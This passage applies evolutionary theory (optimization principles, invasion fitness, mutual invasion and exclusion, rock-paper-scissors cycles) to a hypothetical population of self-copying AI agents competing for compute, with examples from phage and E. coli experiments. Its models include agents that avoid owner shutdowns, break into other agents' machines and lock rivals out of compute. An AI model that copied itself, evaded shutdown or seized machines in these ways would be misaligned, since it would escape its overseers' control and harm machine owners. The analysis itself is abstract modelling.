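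Biologists who assume optimization often predict the traits of real organisms quite well, even though optimization is rare. Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that an ESS is, by definition, the fittest available type in its own environment. A biologist who measures field conditions and calculates the best type for them will therefore often find that type living there.

But this method takes the environment as given. It cannot predict what will happen once the environment changes, for example under new fishing rules or a warmer climate, because the organisms will evolve and alter their surroundings again. Predicting both the new environment and the new type requires either a true optimization principle or a model of the whole feedback between them.

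## How the form of scarcity decides what is maximized

In the compute example, the careful type B beats the fast type A because a fuller pool slows everyone's copying. Suppose instead that free chips are always easy to find, but owners shut down agents at random, and this extra risk of shutdown, μ per week, rises with the number of agents. Copying then stays as fast as ever, and a type grows at c − m − μ, where c is its copying rate and m its ordinary rate of loss.

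A population of A agents keeps growing until μ reaches 0.6 per week. A few B agents added at that point shrink at 0.2 per week, because their growth rate without crowding is only 0.4. If B settles first, μ stops at 0.4 and A can invade at +0.2. So A now replaces B, although neither type has changed. (C, which also grows at 0.6 without crowding, would tie with A.)

Both versions have an optimization principle, but they maximize different scores. *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific* (Mylius and Diekmann, 1995) gave three conditions under which evolution maximizes a fairly simple function, depending on how density acts. Rohr and Loeuille believe this paper was the first to show that how density acts can decide whether evolution maximizes the growth rate r or lifetime copies R0.

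### When selection maximizes growth rate

Write E₀ for uncrowded conditions. Selection maximizes r if crowding does nothing except add the same death rate to every agent:

r(X,E) = r(X,E₀) − μ(E).

Every type loses the same amount, so the order of the types never changes. The demographic equation used earlier to compare r and R0 shows why speed is what counts. Let k(a) be the average rate at which an agent makes copies at age a in uncrowded conditions. With random shutdowns, an agent reaches age a only if it also escapes the extra risk, which has probability e^(−μa). A type therefore breaks even when

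∫ e^(−μa) k(a) da = 1.

This is the equation for the uncrowded growth rate, with μ in place of r, so the highest rate of random shutdowns a type can withstand equals its uncrowded growth rate. An agent that delays copying is exposed to shutdown for longer, so late copies count for less.

Gyllenberg and colleagues note that evolution in this case maximizes the average death rate. In the example, the extra shutdowns rise from 0.4 to 0.6 per week when A replaces B. The same reasoning applies to occasional purges if they are completely indiscriminate. Gyllenberg and colleagues complain that textbooks recommend r for populations that suffer such catastrophes but usually omit this requirement.

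The omission matters. If owners notice A agents twice as easily, A suffers 2μ where B suffers μ. A population of A agents then settles at μ = 0.3, where B grows at 0.1 per week. A population of B agents settles at μ = 0.4, where A shrinks at 0.2 per week. B wins again, even though crowding still acts only through shutdowns. Rueffler, Metz and Van Dooren (2013) point out in *What life cycle graphs can tell about the evolution of life histories* that the deaths must also fall equally on every stage of life, including newborns. Shutdowns that spared agents still setting up would not meet this condition.

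### When selection maximizes lifetime copies

Selection maximizes R0 if crowding cuts every type's lifetime copies by the same proportion:

R0(X,E) = φ(E) × R0(X,E₀).

Here φ(E) is the number of copies an agent makes over its lifetime in environment E, as a fraction of the number it would make without crowding. This happens when traits and crowding act on separate stages of life. Rueffler and colleagues give the example of a plant whose seeds lie in the soil until they sprout as seedlings, which then grow, flower and die. Every plant has to pass through the seedling stage, so the lifetime number of seeds is the chance that a seed becomes a seedling multiplied by the number of seeds a seedling then produces.

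Suppose 10% of one type's seeds and 12% of another's become seedlings, and crowding affects only what happens afterwards. If each seedling produces 50 seeds, the two types have R0s of 5 and 6. If crowding cuts the 50 to 10, they have R0s of 1 and 1.2. The second type's R0 is a fifth higher in either case. Crowding and the differences between types would also act at separate stages of an agent's life if agents competed only to obtain their first chip and types differed only in what they did once they had it.

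The original compute pool also fits the formula, since R0 there is the free share of compute R multiplied by c/m. It fits even though crowding and traits both affect agents that are already running. Metz and colleagues handle such cases by adding an imaginary nursery stage. We can treat each agent as attempting copies at its full rate c, with each attempt succeeding with probability R. Crowding then acts only in the instant between the attempt and the start of the new agent.

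R0 gives a copy made next year the same weight as one made tomorrow. In a growing population, the earlier copy would be worth more because it could start copying itself sooner, but this advantage disappears when the population size is steady. Random shutdowns make delay a disadvantage again, while a shortage that only slows copying does not.

Metz and colleagues also give the exact conditions. Selection maximizes r, whichever environment one measures it in, if and only if

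r(X,E) = α(r(X,E₀), E),

where α is some function that increases with r(X,E₀). The condition for R0 is the same with ln R0 in place of r. In other words, the types must rank in the same order in every environment that a resident can create. Since neither r nor R0 is defined when conditions fluctuate, the environment must also be constant. Metz and colleagues therefore consider these cases much rarer than optimization principles in general, which are already rare.

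According to Gyllenberg and colleagues, it was long "close to dogma" in epidemiology that diseases evolve to maximize R0, the number of new infections that one case causes in an otherwise uninfected population. In their model, where infected hosts neither recover nor reproduce, this rule works if crowding only lowers the hosts' birth rate, but it can fail if healthy hosts start fights that kill healthy and infected hosts alike.

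For example, suppose healthy hosts give birth at a rate of 1.1 per week. All hosts die at a rate of 0.1, plus another 0.1 from fights for each unit of healthy-host density. A mild strain spreads at a rate of 0.2 per unit of healthy-host density and adds 0.1 to the death rate of its hosts, while a severe strain spreads at 0.4 and adds 0.9. Without disease, the density of healthy hosts settles at 10, where the severe strain has an R0 of 2.0 and the mild one 1.7. But the mild strain can persist at a density of 2, while the severe strain needs 3.3, so the mild strain wins. Comparing R0 in an uninfected population is misleading because fights are most frequent there. They kill so many hosts that the severe strain's own deadliness makes less difference than it will once the disease has reduced the density of healthy hosts.

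### Boom and bust

If crowding hurts some types more than others, selection may maximize neither r nor R0. One case is the model of Metz and colleagues, mentioned earlier, in which selection maximizes ln(a)/b. In each period of this boom-and-bust model, a type's numbers change according to

N(next) = a × f^b × N(now).

The variable f measures conditions. It is near 1 when there is little crowding and falls towards 0 as the agents' combined burden on the environment grows. As before, a is the type's growth factor without crowding, and b is its sensitivity to crowding.

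Taking logarithms and averaging over many periods gives the invasion fitness:

ρ = ln(a) + b × (average of ln f).

A resident has a fitness of zero, so the average of ln f in the environment it creates is −ln(a)/b. Putting this into the formula for an invader with traits a′ and b′ gives

ρ = b′ × [ln(a′)/b′ − ln(a)/b].

The invader grows if and only if its ln(a)/b is higher than the resident's. This ratio is the growth rate in perfect conditions divided by the sensitivity to bad ones.

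Let type F have a = 4 and b = 2, and let type H have a = 2 and b = 0.8. F scores 1.386/2 = 0.69 and H scores 0.693/0.8 = 0.87, so H should win, even though in good times it only doubles while F quadruples. When F's population is steady, 4f² = 1, so f = 0.5. A few H agents added to that population multiply by 2 × 0.5^0.8 = 1.15 per period, so their number grows. When H's population is steady, f is about 0.42, and a few added F agents multiply by 4 × 0.42² = 0.71 per period, so their number shrinks.

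The same type wins if conditions fluctuate. Suppose F is the resident and f alternates between 0.8 and about 0.31, whose geometric mean is 0.5.

| Period | f | F multiplies by | H multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 2.56 | 1.67 |
| Bad | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Both together | | 1.00 | 1.32 |

F grows faster than H in every good period, but H gains overall because it loses a fifth of its numbers in a bad period, while F loses three fifths.

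In practice, types with a larger a probably also have a larger b, since an agent that spends everything on copying keeps nothing in reserve. Gyllenberg and colleagues find that with a reasonable trade-off of this kind, the type with the best combination generally has a population that settles at a steady level. Types with large values of both can produce cycles or chaos, so selection in this model tends to lead away from chaos.

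### How long to prepare before copying

Agents might also differ in how long they prepare. Metz and colleagues worked through a similar model for animals and plants, in which individuals that mature later have more offspring per week. For agents, the juvenile period can stand for set-up time, when an agent earns money or arranges access to chips but makes no copies. After T weeks of set-up, it makes T − 1 copies per week, so an agent that sets up for one week or less never makes any. Agents die at rate h during set-up and rate m afterwards. In uncrowded conditions, h is 0.25 per week and m is 0.5 per week.

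An agent survives set-up with probability e^(−hT) and then lasts 1/m weeks on average, so

R0 = (T − 1) × e^(−hT) / m.

A slightly longer set-up increases the copying rate by a fraction 1/(T − 1) per extra week, but a fraction h of the agents die in that week. The two balance when 1/(T − 1) = h, which makes the best set-up time in a given environment

T = 1 + 1/h.

An ESS has to be the best type in the environment it creates, and its R0 there has to equal 1. These two requirements are enough to find the stable T once we know which rates crowding affects.

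When crowding slows copying or shortens working lives, the death rate during set-up stays at 0.25, so T = 1 + 1/0.25 = 5.0. The same T maximizes R0 in uncrowded conditions, where an agent makes about 2.3 copies in its lifetime.

**Crowding adds the same death rate to both stages.** The difference between m and h stays at 0.25, so m = h + 0.25. Substituting this and T = 1 + 1/h into R0 = 1 gives

e^(−(1+h)) / h = h + 0.25.

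When h is 0.39, both sides are about 0.64, so T is 1 + 1/0.39, or about 3.6. Crowding has added 0.14 to each death rate. This equals the type's growth rate without crowding, which is the highest for any value of T.

**Crowding makes only set-up more dangerous.** Now m stays at 0.5, and the equation becomes

e^(−(1+h)) / h = 0.5.

The solution is h = 0.463, which gives a T of about 3.2. Selection here maximizes the death rate during set-up that a type can withstand, which is ln[(T − 1)/m]/T. That rate is 0.463 for the type with a T of about 3.2 and 0.416 for a type with T = 5.

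So the stable set-up time can be 3.2, 3.6 or 5.0 weeks for agents with identical abilities. Crowding that makes set-up more dangerous favors a short set-up time, because the agents have to get through set-up under the crowded conditions they create.

Metz and colleagues consider two more ways in which crowding might act. It might add the same delay to every agent's set-up, as a waiting list for chips would, or it might multiply every set-up time by a common factor, so that agents with longer set-ups are delayed more. The extra time does not increase the copying rate in either case. A fixed delay reduces every type's R0 by the same proportion, so R0 is again the right score. Stretching raises the death rate per week of planned set-up, just as a more dangerous set-up would, so the stable plan is again 3.2 weeks.

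The table covers all six cases. The last two columns show how long set-up takes once the population is crowded, first for an uncrowded m of 0.5 and then for 1.0.

| Effect of crowding | What selection maximizes | Stable T in uncrowded conditions | Actual set-up time, m = 0.5 | Actual set-up time, m = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds equally to both death rates | r | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Adds to deaths after set-up | R0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
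| Slows copying | R0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Adds a fixed delay to set-up | R0 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Stretches set-up | ln[(T − 1)/m]/T | 3.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Adds to deaths during set-up | ln[(T − 1)/m]/T | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

A laboratory test in uncrowded conditions could therefore be quite inaccurate. Agents that take 3.2 weeks to set up in the laboratory might take 5.9 weeks in the wild, even with identical code.

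The effect of a higher death rate among working agents is just as variable. Set-up times rise in two cases, fall in two and stay the same in two. They rise when crowding makes set-up dangerous, because more deaths among working agents relieve the crowding and make a longer set-up safe enough to be worthwhile. When crowding adds to deaths after set-up, it raises the actual death rate of working agents to 1.15 per week whether m starts at 0.5 or 1.0, so there is no higher death rate to compare.

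These patterns do not match the scores. Three of the cases maximize R0, but a higher m shortens the actual set-up time in only one of them. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) conclude in *Even in the odd cases when evolution optimizes, unrelated population dynamical details* that an optimization principle helps with the calculation but has in general "no further biological relevance". That seems a little harsh, since we can use the score to work out which type wins. But knowing only that selection maximized lifetime copies, we could not say whether more frequent shutdowns would go with longer or shorter set-up times.

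### While compute is still plentiful

These results all describe a population that has reached its limits. While compute is plentiful, the type with the higher growth rate gains share, whatever form scarcity takes later. In the original pool, A leads early because its growth rate is initially 0.2 per week higher than B's. If that difference lasted ten weeks, the ratio of A to B would rise by a factor of e^(0.2 × 10), or about 7.4.

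The advantage ends well before the pool is full. The ratio of A to B grows at the difference between the two growth rates:

(1.0R − 0.4) − (0.5R − 0.1) = 0.5R − 0.3.

A gains on B only while more than 60% of the compute is free. If ten agents of each type start in an empty pool, they pass that point around week 15, when about 40,000 agents are running and A outnumbers B by roughly 13 to one. After that, B gains on A, although A's numbers keep rising for a while. Selection therefore favors the fastest copier only for about the first 15 weeks.

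Biologists have observed the same reversal in viruses. The review *The adaptive evolution of virulence* reports that modelers agree that if faster-spreading strains also do more harm, harmful strains should do better early in an epidemic, when uninfected hosts are abundant, and lose ground later. Berngruber, Froissart and colleagues tested this prediction in *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics* (2013), using phage λ, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*.

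*Evolution of virulence in emerging epidemics*, a later paper with nearly the same title, describes the virus's two ways to reproduce. The virus can make the cell produce new viruses and then burst it, or it can insert its genes into the bacterial chromosome and lie dormant, so that the cell copies them every time it divides. Berngruber and colleagues let the ordinary, latent virus compete with a virulent mutant in continuous cultures of bacteria. The mutant was strongly favored early in the epidemic but lost to the latent virus as infection became more common, because viruses released from a burst cell need uninfected cells to enter, and few were left.

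The early phase may matter more in populations where new variants appear quickly. According to the virulence review, the assumption that the ecology settles between invasions is too restrictive for many parasites, because they have short generations, huge populations and high mutation rates. If variants of an agent appeared every few days, many rounds of selection could happen before the pool filled up.

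Expansion can also last longer if the pool of compute keeps growing. Suppose it grows at a constant rate g per week. A resident that keeps pace also grows at g, so an invader has to grow faster than g, instead of faster than zero. The resident leaves a share R = (m + g)/c of the compute free, which is 0.4 + g for A and 0.2 + 2g for B. B leaves less free, and so wins, as long as g is below 0.2. Above that rate A wins while the growth continues, but the pool would have to double at least every three and a half weeks or so.

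## When selection maximizes nothing

In every compute example so far, some score predicts which type wins, although the score changes with the form of scarcity. Many populations have no such score. Showing that a population has none is often easier than finding one, because a score ranks all the types in one order, and a single pair or trio that fits no order rules it out. For example, two types can each invade the other, two types can each keep the other out, or three types can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

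### Two types that each invade the other

Suppose agents of one type earn their money by translating documents and agents of another type by writing code. They have different customers, so they compete at half strength: a coder slows a translator's growth only half as much as another translator would, and vice versa. Either type could sustain 60,000 agents on its own, and each grows at

0.4 × [1 − (own number + 0.5 × other number) / 60,000]

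per week. Once 60,000 translators have settled, a few coders grow at 0.4 × (1 − 30,000/60,000) = 0.2 per week. Swap the two types and the result is the same. Each type would need the higher score, so no score exists. Neither type replaces the other, and the population settles at 40,000 of each.

A weaker type can survive alongside a stronger one because it competes mostly with itself. If translators could sustain 80,000 agents and coders only 50,000, a few coders among translators would still grow at 0.08 per week, and the two populations would settle at about 73,300 translators and 13,300 coders.

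In the original compute pool, the free share of compute was enough to describe a newcomer's environment. Here the description takes two numbers, the unmet demand for translation and the unmet demand for code. Geritz and colleagues note that a given number of types can generally coexist only if the environment has at least that many independent components. In *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004) expect real environments to have many components and conclude that evolution will almost never optimize in nature. But they add that some components matter more than others.

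If translators and coders competed at 95% strength instead of 50%, they could coexist only if their capacities were within about 5% of each other. Ranking types by capacity would then predict the winner for most pairs, though it would still fail for pairs close enough in capacity to coexist.

### Two types that each keep the other out

Now suppose that translators and coders sabotage each other, so that an agent of the other type does 1.5 times as much harm as one of an agent's own type. With capacities of 60,000 again, a few coders among settled translators have a growth rate of 0.4 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.2 per week, and so do a few translators among settled coders. Whichever type settles first therefore stays. A score would have to rank each type below the other, which is again impossible.

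This pattern, called mutual exclusion, can protect a type that looks inferior. A settled type that sustains 50,000 agents could keep out one that would sustain 70,000, because the newcomers would shrink at about 0.03 per week while they were rare. Predicting which type would be running therefore requires knowing their history as well as their properties.

In theory, bacteria that make a toxin and bacteria that the toxin kills can exclude each other in this way when they are well mixed. A few toxin-makers among many susceptible cells release too little toxin to make a difference, yet making it reduces their own growth. When toxin-makers are common, the toxin kills any susceptible newcomers.

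### Three types in a circle

Three types of agent that share a pool of compute can replace each other in a circle. As before, each type copies itself at c times the free share of compute and disappears at 0.2 per week. Fast copiers have c = 1.0 and no security. Defended agents spend some effort on security, which lowers their c to 0.8. Raiders have a c of only 0.6, but they can also break into fast copiers' machines and install themselves there. A raider gains copies this way at 0.3 per week times the share of the pool that fast copiers occupy. A fast copier loses its machine at 0.3 per week times the share that raiders occupy. Raiders can't break into each other's machines or those of defended agents.

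| Invader | Fast copiers settled (20% free) | Raiders settled (33% free) | Defended agents settled (25% free) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast copiers | 0 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Raiders | +0.16 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Defended agents | −0.04 | +0.07 | 0 |

Raiders take over from fast copiers because there is so much to steal. Defended agents then take over from raiders, which copy slowly and have no agents left to rob. Once the raiders are gone, security wastes resources, and fast copiers take over from defended agents. Each takeover replaces a type with one that is fitter under current conditions, but after three takeovers the population is back where it began. The free share of compute goes from 20% to 33%, then to 25% and back to 20%, so the environment does not get steadily worse either.

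This sequence assumes that each type appears only after the last takeover has finished. If all three are present together, they can coexist, with fast copiers and raiders each making up a sixth of the pool and defended agents about 42%. With the numbers used here, the mixture slowly returns to these shares after a small disturbance. In other circles, the shares swing more and more widely until one type dies out.

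Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a cycle among male side-blotched lizards, which get mates by holding a territory, guarding a mate or sneaking. When guarding is common, territory holders do better than guarders. When sneaking is common, guarders do better than sneakers, and when holding a territory is common, sneakers do better than territory holders. Self-copying computer programs have gone through similar cycles.

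### Why there are only three patterns

Apart from complications with ties, a population with no optimization principle must contain mutual invasion, mutual exclusion or a circle of three. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of an optimisation principle* (Gyllenberg and Service, 2012) proved this under mild conditions, which Gyllenberg and colleagues restate. An invader's fitness must change continuously as the invader's or the resident's traits change. The set of types must also be a separable metric space, which covers any traits that a finite list of measurements can describe.

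The reason is easy to see with only a few types and no ties. If no pair shows mutual invasion or mutual exclusion, one type in every pair beats the other. The types can then be ranked unless some of them form a circle, and any circle of more than three types contains a circle of three. For example, suppose B beats A, C beats B, D beats C and A beats D. If A also beats C, then A, B and C form a circle, and if C beats A, then A, C and D form one.

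Continuity matters when there are infinitely many types, because continuous fitness rules out consistent orders that no single number per type can reproduce. One example is an order that ranks types by one trait and uses a second trait only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second, when both traits vary continuously.

The wording of the exact theorem accounts for ties. It counts mutual invasion as a degenerate circle in which one type appears twice, since a type always ties with itself. It also counts a pair as mutually exclusive if one type shrinks among the other while the other holds steady. A score would lead to a contradiction in both cases.

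A pairwise invasibility plot shows all three patterns. Reflecting the plot across its diagonal matches each pairing with the one in which the two types swap roles. If there is an optimization principle, every plus lands on a minus and vice versa. Two types can invade each other where a plus lands on a plus, and they exclude each other where a minus lands on a minus.

A circle passes this test because each of its pairs has one winner, but comparing two columns of the plot reveals it. In the table above, fast copiers and raiders can at least hold steady among fast copiers, while raiders and defended agents can do so among raiders. Neither list contains the other. If one number measured how harsh each environment was, every type that could survive in the harsher one could also survive in the milder one, so one list would contain the other. On a plot, the mismatch appears as a rectangle with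 plus signs (or zeros) at two opposite corners and minus signs at the other two. Gyllenberg and colleagues show that a population has an optimization principle if its plot passes the reflection test and contains no such rectangle.

### How one type becomes two

The translators and coders were different from the start. But selection can also create such a pair from a single type, even if every new type differs only slightly from its parent. Biologists call this *evolutionary branching*. Dieckmann and Doebeli (1999) study it in *On the Origin of Species by Sympatric Speciation*, using a standard model of competition. The evolving trait might be the size of a bird's beak, which determines the size of the seeds the bird eats.

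For agents, let the trait x describe the kind of work a type is best at, with x = 0 for the work in greatest demand. A type x on its own can sustain K(x) agents. Two types whose traits differ by d compete at strength α(d), which is 1 for identical types and falls as they become less alike. Both are bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves:

K(x) = K₀ e^(−x²/2σK²) and α(d) = e^(−d²/2σα²).

The width σK measures how widely demand is spread over kinds of work, and σα measures how different two types must be before they largely stop competing. When K(x) agents of type x have settled, a rare invader y faces competition equal to α(x − y)K(x) and can tolerate K(y). Its fitness is therefore

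s = r[1 − α(x − y)K(x)/K(y)],

where r is the growth rate without competition.

With σα = 1, σK = 2 and the resident at x = 2, an invader at 1.9 has a fitness of about +0.05r and one at 2.1 about −0.05r, so the population moves towards 0. Very similar types compete at almost full strength, so at this stage capacity decides the outcome. Doebeli and Ispolatov (2018) explain in *Symmetric competition as a general model for single-species adaptive dynamics* that the capacity curve alone determines which point the population moves towards, and the competition curve only affects what happens once it gets there. Capacity rises with every takeover along the way, so an observer might well conclude that selection was maximizing it.

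When the resident reaches x = 0, where capacity is highest, an invader's fitness becomes

s = r[1 − e^(−(y²/2)(1/σα² − 1/σK²))].

If σα is smaller than σK, an invader's fitness is positive for every y other than 0. An invader at y = 1 has about 12% less capacity than the resident but faces 39% less competition, because it does work that the residents do less well. Its fitness is r(1 − 0.607/0.882), or about 0.31r. An invader at y = −1 has the same fitness. Selection has led the population to the point of highest capacity, but that point is a fitness minimum, where any other type could invade.

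A resident at 0 and an invader at 1 can each invade the other, so both persist. Geritz and colleagues show why such pairs move apart when the two types are similar. Each resident has a fitness of zero, and near a branching point, types between the residents have negative fitness and only types outside the pair have positive fitness. For instance, with equal numbers of agents at −0.5 and +0.5, a newcomer at 0 shrinks at about 0.07r, but a newcomer at 0.6 grows at about 0.03r. A newcomer that grows replaces the nearest resident, which widens the gap. A branching point appears on the plot as a crossing where a vertical line lies in plus territory just above and just below the diagonal.

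Dieckmann and Doebeli also simulated individuals that were born and died, with about one birth in a thousand producing a slightly different type. They set σK to 1, σα to 0.4 and K₀ to 500. The asexual population evolved to the peak of the capacity curve and then split in two. Sexual populations that mated at random never split, because mating between the two kinds kept producing intermediates. They did split when individuals could evolve a preference for mates like themselves. Agents that copy themselves whole are closer to the asexual case, although agents that merged parts of each other's code might not be.

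Polechová and Barton (2005), in *Speciation through competition*, object that the two clusters are only temporary. In the example with σα = 1 and σK = 2, the two branches move out to about −0.99 and +0.99, where each can split again. Polechová and Barton argue that, given enough time, an asexual population in this model fills the whole range of types until all of them have equal fitness. Here that would mean a bell curve of types with a standard deviation of about 1.7 and a total of 2K₀ agents, twice as many as the best single type could reach alone. They also cite work by Gyllenberg and Meszéna showing that, without mutation, arbitrarily small changes to the model can break up this continuous spread. The dispute matters to biologists who want to explain why species are distinct, but it makes little difference to whether selection maximizes anything, because on either view no single type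 wins.

If σα is larger than σK, the population stops at x = 0. With σα = 3 and σK = 2, an invader at y = 1 has a fitness of −0.07r, and x = 0 is an evolutionarily stable strategy. Capacity is highest there, but selection does not maximize capacity in general. Types at −1 and +1 have equal capacity, yet each can invade the other with a fitness of about 0.20r. If those were the only types available, they would coexist, and a score based on capacity would wrongly predict that neither had an advantage when rare. Capacity is an optimization principle in this model only if competition is equally strong between all types, so that α is always 1.

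### Toxins and a game of rock-paper-scissors

Biologists have built a circle in the laboratory from three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain made colicin, a toxin that kills other *E. coli*. A second was sensitive to the toxin. The third was resistant because it had changes in the proteins that let the toxin in. Those proteins also help a cell take up nutrients, so resistance slowed growth, though less than making the toxin did.

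The experimenters measured relative fitness by growing two strains together for a day and dividing the logarithm of one strain's growth factor by the logarithm of the other's. In liquid, the resistant strain had a relative fitness of 0.59 against the sensitive strain and 1.91 against the toxin-maker. So the sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrew the toxin-maker. The toxin-maker, in turn, killed the sensitive strain.

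They then put all three strains together in three kinds of surroundings, with three replicates of each:

- In shaken flasks of liquid, every cell could meet every other.
- On undisturbed plates, the bacteria grew on a solid surface. Each day the experimenters pressed the plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which carried over some cells in the same pattern.
- On mixed plates, they pressed the old plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

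On the undisturbed plates, all three strains stayed abundant for the whole week, about 66 generations. Photographs showed resistant patches advancing on toxin-makers and toxin-makers advancing on sensitive patches. In the flasks and on the mixed plates, the sensitive strain and the toxin-maker fell below detectable levels, leaving only the resistant strain.

The strain that survived in the flasks therefore loses to the sensitive strain when the two grow together. It won because the toxin-makers killed off the sensitive strain first, and it then outgrew the toxin-makers. A ranking based on contests between two strains would not have predicted this outcome.

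The death rates in the researchers' simulation show that mixing also changes the pattern. In each step, a cell on the grid died with probability 1/4 if it was sensitive and had no toxin-makers nearby, 5/16 if it was resistant, and 1/3 if it was a toxin-maker. Toxin raised a sensitive cell's probability of death by 3/4 times the share of nearby sites that toxin-makers held. In a well-mixed population, a few toxin-makers cannot invade sensitive cells, because they die more often and their toxin is spread too thinly to matter. A few sensitive cells cannot invade toxin-makers either. An empty site fills with a probability equal to the occupied share of its neighborhood, so toxin-makers on their own settle at two thirds of the sites. Sensitive cells among them die with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4, compared with 1/3 for the toxin-makers. Toxin-makers therefore displace sensitive cells, which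 completes the circle, only where they are already concentrated, as they are at the edge of a patch.

The researchers stopped the experiment after only a week because the sensitive cells had started to produce resistant mutants of their own, which might have changed the outcome. The experiment shows that the circle can keep three strains going for dozens of generations, and that stirring the same strains can leave only one survivor.

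### Rising fitness in the long-term experiment

The best evidence for the opposing view comes from the experiment mentioned earlier that has followed *E. coli* in flasks for tens of thousands of generations. Richard Lenski, who runs it, describes the design in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* Twelve populations live in a medium in which the sugar glucose limits growth. Each day a researcher moves 1% of every population to fresh medium, where the cells multiply about a hundredfold over 6.7 generations until the glucose runs out. The bacteria reproduce asexually, and all variation comes from new mutations. This design makes the experiment an especially fair test of the idea that selection steadily improves one thing.

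Lenski's group measures progress by growing evolved bacteria together with their ancestor, revived from a frozen sample. If the ancestor doubles four times while the evolved strain doubles six times, the evolved strain has a relative fitness of 1.5. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, found that relative fitness was still rising and described the rise with a power law, a curve that climbs ever more slowly but has no upper limit. According to the review *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, all the populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations, though a biologist twenty years earlier might have expected them to reach their optimum after a few thousand.

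The same flasks also provide some of the clearest evidence of coexistence. For *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations* (2017), Good, McDonald and colleagues sequenced DNA from all twelve populations every 500 generations, which let them follow mutations as they spread. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* reports that in some populations, separate lineages coexisted for more than 10,000 generations while new mutations kept taking over within each. The science site Elements (2017) reported that at least nine of the twelve populations had split into lineages that did not displace one another.

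It is hard to believe that the lineages coexisted for so long only because they were nearly equal in fitness and competing slowly, since mutations took over within lineages much faster than any lineage took over the population. In one population, experiments also showed directly that each lineage has an advantage when it is rare. Its two strains, named L and S for their large and small colonies, persisted together for more than 14,000 generations. Both kept evolving, and no third strain arose that could replace them, according to *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*.

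Bacteria can turn a single food into two by producing waste that they can also eat. In related experiments, *E. coli* grew on glucose and acetate. The cells eat glucose first, releasing more acetate as they do, and switch to acetate when the glucose runs out. Several populations evolved two coexisting types that differed in how long they took to switch. A medium that looks like a one-number environment to the experimenter may therefore need a second number to describe it, the concentration of a food the bacteria have made.

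Fitness measured against the ancestor can keep rising while two lineages coexist, because the opponent in that test never changes. In the earlier example, translators and coders compete at half strength and have a capacity of 60,000 each. A new type of coder with a capacity of 72,000 competes at full strength with the old coders and replaces them, but the translators remain. A better translator may then replace the old translators. Both lineages can keep improving in this way as long as neither gets so far ahead that it drives out the other, and every new type will beat the original of its own kind.

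Yet a type's performance against the ancestor does not predict which other types it can replace. Among the original coders, translators grow at 0.20 per week and the improved coders at only 0.07, so translators rank first on this test. But translators can't displace the improved coders, which grow at 0.23 per week when they are rare among translators. A score that ranks the two types fails, even though both do better than the ancestor on the same test.

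The rise does count against one of the three patterns. If takeovers in the flasks mostly formed cycles, descendants would sometimes be no better than their distant ancestors, just as defended agents lose to the fast copiers that preceded the raiders. That has not been the overall trend over tens of thousands of generations. A late strain would probably beat a very early one, but two lineages that share a flask will probably both still be there after the next takeover.

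## Selection that reduces the number of copies

When the careful type B replaced the fast type A in the compute pool, the number of running agents rose from 60,000 to 80,000. Selection can also lower the number of agents, and each further takeover can lower it again.

### A contest that rewards effort

Suppose 1,000 units of compute become available each week, and agents get shares in proportion to the effort they put into seizing it, for example by outbidding rivals or locking them out of machines. An agent with effort x uses x units of compute on that effort and 1 unit on upkeep. A type multiplies if its agents receive more compute than they use, and shrinks if they receive less.

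If N agents all make the same effort x, each receives 1000/N and pays 1 + x. Their numbers settle where the two are equal, at

N = 1000 / (1 + x).

Now add one agent with effort y. A resident's effort of x brings in the 1 + x units that the resident needs, so each unit of effort wins (1 + x)/x units of compute. The newcomer's effort earns at the same rate, which makes its net gain

y(1 + x)/x − (1 + y) = y/x − 1.

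This is positive whenever y is greater than x. For example, among 500 residents with effort 1, a newcomer with effort 4 receives 8 units a week, uses 5 and keeps 3. As its type spreads, each unit of effort brings in less, and the old residents no longer receive as much as they use. The new type ends up with 200 agents and a net gain of zero. An agent with effort 9 can then displace this type in the same way.

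| Effort of residents | Number of agents | Compute spent on upkeep | Compute spent on the contest | Compute won per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 900 | 1.11 |

The agents always use the whole flow, but more and more of it goes on fighting over the flow.

This contest has an optimization principle, because selection always favors more effort. The type with more effort wins every pairing, and the last column, which measures how generous the environment is, falls with every takeover. But effort is not the same as growth rate or number of copies. A lone agent would receive all 1,000 units however little effort it made, so it would gain 998 units a week with effort 1 and only 990 with effort 9. If the number of agents were held at 100, their average net gain would fall from 8 units to zero as effort rose from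 1 to 9, which counts against reading the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem to mean that selection always raises average fitness.

Trees compete in a similar way. As Dieckmann and Ferrière describe it, a taller tree gets more light and shades its neighbors, so selection favors height. But growing wood uses energy that could have gone into seeds, and tall trees may take longer to mature. A forest of tall trees can therefore have fewer trees, or recover more slowly, than a forest of short ones.

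### When the winners are also more numerous

Selection raises total numbers if the population affects growth only through its total size. In Rohr and Loeuille's model, a type grows at rate r − αN, where r is its growth rate without crowding, N is the number of residents and α is how much each resident slows its growth.

If α depends only on the type that suffers the crowding, a newcomer can invade only if r/α, the number at which its own population would settle, is greater than N. This rule can fail when α depends on the traits of both types, for example when residents that fight harder do more damage.

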